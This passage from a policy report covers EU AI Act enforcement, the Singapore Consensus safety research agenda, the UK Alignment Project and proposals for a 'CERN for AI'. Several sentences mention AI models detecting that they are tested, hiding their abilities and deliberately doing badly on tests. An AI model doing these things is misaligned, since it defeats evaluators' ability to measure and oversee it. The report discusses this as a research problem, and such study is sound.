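The Commission appoints the panel's members and, on their recommendation, its chair. The AI Office receives the panel's alerts and also helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Office has also chosen Alessandro Abate, whose name is on the panel's list, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). Close contact helps officials use the scientists' advice, but it makes the panel a weaker check on the Office.

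A trade dispute could affect how the Commission handles an alert. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under another law in July, President Trump threatened substantial tariffs. A Commission that feared more tariffs might prefer to close an alert about an American model quietly. The 2025 regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although the Office must give them when it refuses a request for documents. The regulation also does not clearly require anyone to publish alerts. The Commission could fix much of this by publishing the number of alerts each year and its reasons for closing any of them, leaving out the companies' secrets.

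### Beyond the European market

An order to withdraw a model applies only in the EU. Foreign developers that sell there must obey the Act and appoint a European representative, but a company could comply with an order by leaving the EU market and selling the same model everywhere else. Open-weight models are even harder to withdraw, since the Commission cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

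Global companies may adapt to the rules of a market as large as Europe's because making a separate product for it can cost too much. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, put the charging port that EU law required on iPhones sold worldwide. But in 2024 Meta withheld some of its AI models from Europe because of uncertainty about the rules there.

Some of the EU's duties on AI developers are more likely than others to have effects outside Europe. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a risk assessment or stronger protection against theft for the European version will also cover the version sold in Brazil. Christoph suggests that regulators elsewhere could build on the information companies give the EU. But a developer can easily add an identity check for European users alone, or switch a feature off only in Europe. A company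 that gives its model away and earns little in Europe also has little incentive to comply.

Virkkunen has continued to seek an international agreement despite American resistance. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Finland and Norway have proposed a global organisation to monitor AI safety, and the EU supports the plan, which 20 more countries have signed.

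## Shared research agendas and proposals for a joint laboratory

The EU's AI Office can order a company to make a model safer, but the company can only use methods that already exist. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a large AI model is safe, or how to test one reliably when it can detect that it is being tested. Scientists from many countries have therefore tried to agree on which research is most urgent, and a few governments have begun funding it together. Some people want to go further and build a joint laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre near Geneva.

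### What companies leave undone

Companies pay for a good deal of safety research, because customers avoid chatbots that insult them and agents that delete their files. They have less reason to pay for work that helps their competitors just as much, or that delays a product. Suppose a $30 million study of how models hide their abilities would save each of five developers $20 million in accidents and save the public $500 million. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $10 million, although everyone together would gain $570 million. If the study also showed that the developer's next model needed another month of work, costing $100 million in lost sales, the developer would lose $110 million.

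Safety research inside a company can lose priority to products, as OpenAI's record shows. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control AI far more capable than people. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

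Alignment research is about making AI systems do what people intend. Public-good alignment means safety research guided by the public interest, with open results. AI companies do some of it and publish many safety papers, but they choose the questions and can withhold unfavorable results. Philanthropists have not filled the gap. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

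### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 people from universities, AI companies, governments and non-profit groups to discuss priorities for technical safety research. The participants came from 11 countries. A committee of eight had prepared a draft that drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British institute. The committee included Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Participants could comment on the draft in writing and in person, and after several rounds of comments the organisers published the points of broad agreement as the *Singapore Consensus* (2025).

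They divided the research into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure what a model can do and how much harm it might cause. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result. Control covers how to monitor a system in use and intervene when it goes wrong. Together they are meant to provide defence in depth, so that if one safeguard misses a fault, another may catch it.

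Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) published the outcome that July in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18 and 19 May 2026 |
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Planning or steering committee | 8 people | 14 people |
| Main research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same, plus societal resilience |
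| Companion report | None | Ten principles for managing AI agents |

Societal resilience means preparing for failures and misuse that nobody prevented, for example by repairing vulnerable software faster or screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 it was a subsection of the section on control. Casper and colleagues gave it its own section because incidents had multiplied during the year, especially those involving cyberattacks and sexual abuse images.

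They also put new emphasis on two technical problems. Open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, and users can remove their safeguards. Developers had also started using AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests, so their staff may struggle to check that supervision. The companion report on agents covers more practical matters, such as least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access its task requires.

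Contributors to the second meeting included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 2025 list of contributors had included staff of several of the American companies but none of these Chinese ones. Neither list included anyone from the American government's testing institute.

The participants could agree more easily because they had to make few choices. The second edition sets out several priorities in each of seven policy areas, from child safety to loss of control. A funder who can afford ten projects will find good candidates in it but little help in ranking them.

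Casper and colleagues also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will achieve little unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. The Hugging Face break-in, which resulted from neglected cybersecurity, was an incident of this kind. More research would help more with problems that nobody can yet solve, such as catching a model that deliberately does badly on a test.

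The Singapore meetings are for invited experts, while the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds larger conferences. The first was in Paris in February 2025. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in 2026, and called it the most important AI governance meeting of the year. The attendance shows how many researchers now care about the subject, but it isn't evidence that governments listened.

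### Which research can rivals share?

Casper and colleagues argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned often helps every party "at little to no competitive cost". They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. They reason that one company's accident can turn the public against the whole industry, and that a criminal can use a model from one country to attack any other.

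Filters for training data fit this argument well. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit group, and the British AI Security Institute removed text useful for making biological weapons from the training data for several models of about 7 billion parameters. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtered models resisted this much better than models with other safeguards. Filtering increased the computing needed by less than 1 percent and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. A company that gives such a filter to a rival therefore loses almost nothing, and it benefits because the rival's model becomes less useful to terrorists. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt.

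Some safety research is also commercially valuable, which makes it harder to share. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of it in 2017, partly as safety research. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method made models better at following instructions, and it soon helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A company that discovered something similar today would have a strong reason to keep it secret, and the US government would have a strong reason to keep it from China.

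Much research on agents falls between these examples. Casper and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the use of agents. If so, the first company to solve those problems could win many customers, and it would give up revenue by sharing the solution. Ben Bucknall of Oxford University and colleagues, whose work the Singapore writers cite, considered cooperation between rival states. They warned that it could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They thought the most promising subjects were shared good practice and methods for verifying agreements. These are narrower than the Singapore agenda, but two governments would need them before they could trust each other's promises about AI.

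### The Alignment Project

The British AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, the largest international fund of this kind, in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other backers include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

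The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and chose 60 after expert reviewers had assessed the full proposals. Funding averages about £450,000 per project. The successful projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

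UK AISI described three of the grants:

- Bengio's LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and training gives the checker as little tendency as possible to pursue goals of its own.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems. One of their subjects is what an AI should remember and what it should forget, a choice that nobody can make for a human employee.
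- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Ordinary training produces good models, but researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions it will settle on.

This is mostly basic research that a company with a product to launch would probably put off. The funding is both public and private, with about a fifth coming from OpenAI. Zico Kolter, one of the project's advisers, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Bengio is another adviser, and his organisation won a grant. Outside reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals, so the grants may have been chosen without either man's influence. Even so, the overlaps show how few senior people the field has and how hard it is to fund the research without involving the companies.

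The funding is also too uncertain for a researcher to plan five years of work around it. In February the government promised a second round for the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

### How CERN works

CERN has had steadier support. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, when none of them could easily afford the particle accelerators their physicists wanted. By 2025 it had 25 member states. Each sends two delegates to the CERN Council, usually an official and a scientist, but has only one vote. The Council sets the research programme, approves the budget and appoints the director-general.

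CERN's members contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, roughly in proportion to their national incomes. Germany pays about a fifth of this and Slovenia less than 1 percent, but each has one vote. Institutes from many other countries, including the United States and China, help build and pay for the detectors.

CERN's founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to make its results public. Politics has still affected who can take part. CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

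### Three plans with one name

People who call for a "CERN for AI" may want different things. Some want a shared computing facility for researchers who cannot afford the chips. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that assembles open training data, petitioned for a public supercomputer with about 100,000 AI chips. Others want a laboratory that works only on safety, like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described.

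The most radical plan is a single joint developer of frontier models. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. It would build the most advanced AI in one highly secure facility, and governments would forbid everyone else to train models with more than a set amount of computing power. In 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a looser version, an international research collaboration on human-level AI alongside an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

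| Version | Some of its proponents | What governments had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing facility | LAION; the European Commission | The EU had invited bids for seven large AI data centres |
| Safety-only laboratory | Ho and colleagues | Several had funded grants and national institutes, but not a joint laboratory |
| Single joint developer | Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis; Hassabis, in a looser form | No government had adopted the plan |

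### What Europe is building

The European Union has done the most, concentrating on computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission likened its plan for huge AI data centres, called gigafactories, to a CERN for AI. It opened bidding on 30 July 2026, offering €10 billion for seven sites and hoping to attract another €20 billion from private investors. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that each site should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, about four times the power of the data centres now running in the EU. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was firmly committed and that the chips would still be American.

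The gigafactories resemble CERN in scale more than in organisation. Companies will bid to build them, and the main aim is to catch up with the United States and China. Building a data centre with public money does not settle who will own the infrastructure, who will govern it or which communities will benefit. Kettmaier (2026) argued in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, written a month before the bidding opened, that these were the real questions about a European CERN for AI.

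On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will be a joint non-profit laboratory that combines public computing time with private money. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) put the private commitments at €800 million over five years. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

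Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, adds that EFAI will do open research on new designs, such as models of the physical world. It puts the computing budget at 100 million chip-hours a year. That would run about 11,400 chips around the clock (100 million ÷ 8,760 hours), roughly a ninth of the chips in a single gigafactory.

EFAI's open research and non-profit status fit part of the definition of public-good alignment, but its stated purpose does not, because the founders want European "sovereign" AI and less reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. EFAI could still be used for safety research, and a new design might prove easier to understand than today's models. But a laboratory that must show Europe can compete will face some of the same pressure as a company to put capability first.

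### The cost of keeping up

Cost is the most obvious objection to any of these plans. The figures below cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a sense of scale. The estimate for OpenAI comes from the research group Epoch AI.

| Programme or company | Money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | First round of grants |
| EFAI | Over €1 billion | Initial funding |
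| CERN | About 1.2 billion Swiss francs | Members' contributions for one year |
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion, if private investors join | Seven sites |
| OpenAI | About $7 billion | Computing in 2024 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $91 billion | Capital spending in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres |

Alphabet was spending about $250 million a day, which would exceed a year of contributions to CERN in less than a week. Much of that money bought computers for serving customers, which a laboratory would not need, but spending has grown since then. Casper and colleagues expect AI investment in 2026 to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which means at least about $500 billion.

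A public developer that tried to match the leading companies would therefore need tens of billions a year. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that supports a European CERN for AI, estimated that its version would cost €30 to 35 billion over the first three years. Governments have funded projects on that scale before, but usually in defence or space.

A safety laboratory could manage with far less, because it would study models instead of competing to build the largest ones. Companies might refuse it access to their models, as Ho and colleagues warned, but open-weight models could partly make up for that. If these are only 3 to 12 months behind the companies' models, the laboratory could do much of its work on them without needing permission. It would still miss dangers that appear first in the newest models, and governments most need to know about those.

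### Secrets and staff

CERN can welcome thousands of visiting scientists because its particle collider can't be stolen and its results are meant for publication. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a drive the size of a phone, so one dishonest visitor to a joint AI laboratory could give the model to a hostile state.

Supporters of a joint developer accept that it would need very strict security. A safety laboratory could keep the models in one protected place and let outside scientists run experiments on them remotely but not copy them. That would protect the weights fairly well but not the ideas, since a researcher can remember a training method and use it elsewhere.

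Some of those ideas would also be dangerous. CERN can ban military work because its experiments have little direct military use, but a method that makes an AI agent more reliable will also make a military agent more reliable. The laboratory could reduce this problem by choosing subjects such as data filters and by reviewing sensitive papers before publication. It would then have to explain which results it was withholding and why, or lose some of the trust that open research is supposed to build.

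A joint AI laboratory may have more trouble attracting staff than money. Physicists who wanted to look for the Higgs boson couldn't do that work at a company, but AI researchers can work in industry, and Meta reportedly offered some of them packages worth more than $100 million in 2025.

UK AISI's experience suggests that pay may not be a decisive obstacle to recruitment. Good computing resources and priority access to leading models have helped it recruit over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Whether such moves make AI safer overall depends on what the researchers could have changed by staying. A researcher who can stop a bad launch is probably more useful inside the company, but one whose warnings are ignored there may do more good by leaving and publishing them.

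### Who would control a joint developer?

A single developer of the most advanced AI would hold extraordinary power, especially if governments banned its competitors. A coup inside the organisation or a bad decision by its council could affect everyone, and no rival could limit the damage. Supporters of a single developer reply that a few private companies already hold much of this power, and that a body answerable to many governments would at least have to justify itself to them. That is a fair criticism of the present arrangement, but it does not show that one developer is safer than several. Bengio has instead suggested a network of publicly funded laboratories in several democracies, so that none could fail or seize control without the others noticing. A network would cost more, and secrets could leak from more places.

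Agreeing on voting rules would also be difficult. Under CERN's rule of one vote per country, the United States could supply most of the chips and knowledge and still be outvoted by a coalition of small states. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought have examined Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as an alternative. Its members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States began with 61 percent of the votes. The United States might accept such terms for AI, but China would have little reason to. If China stayed out and kept building its own models, the joint project would still be racing against it.
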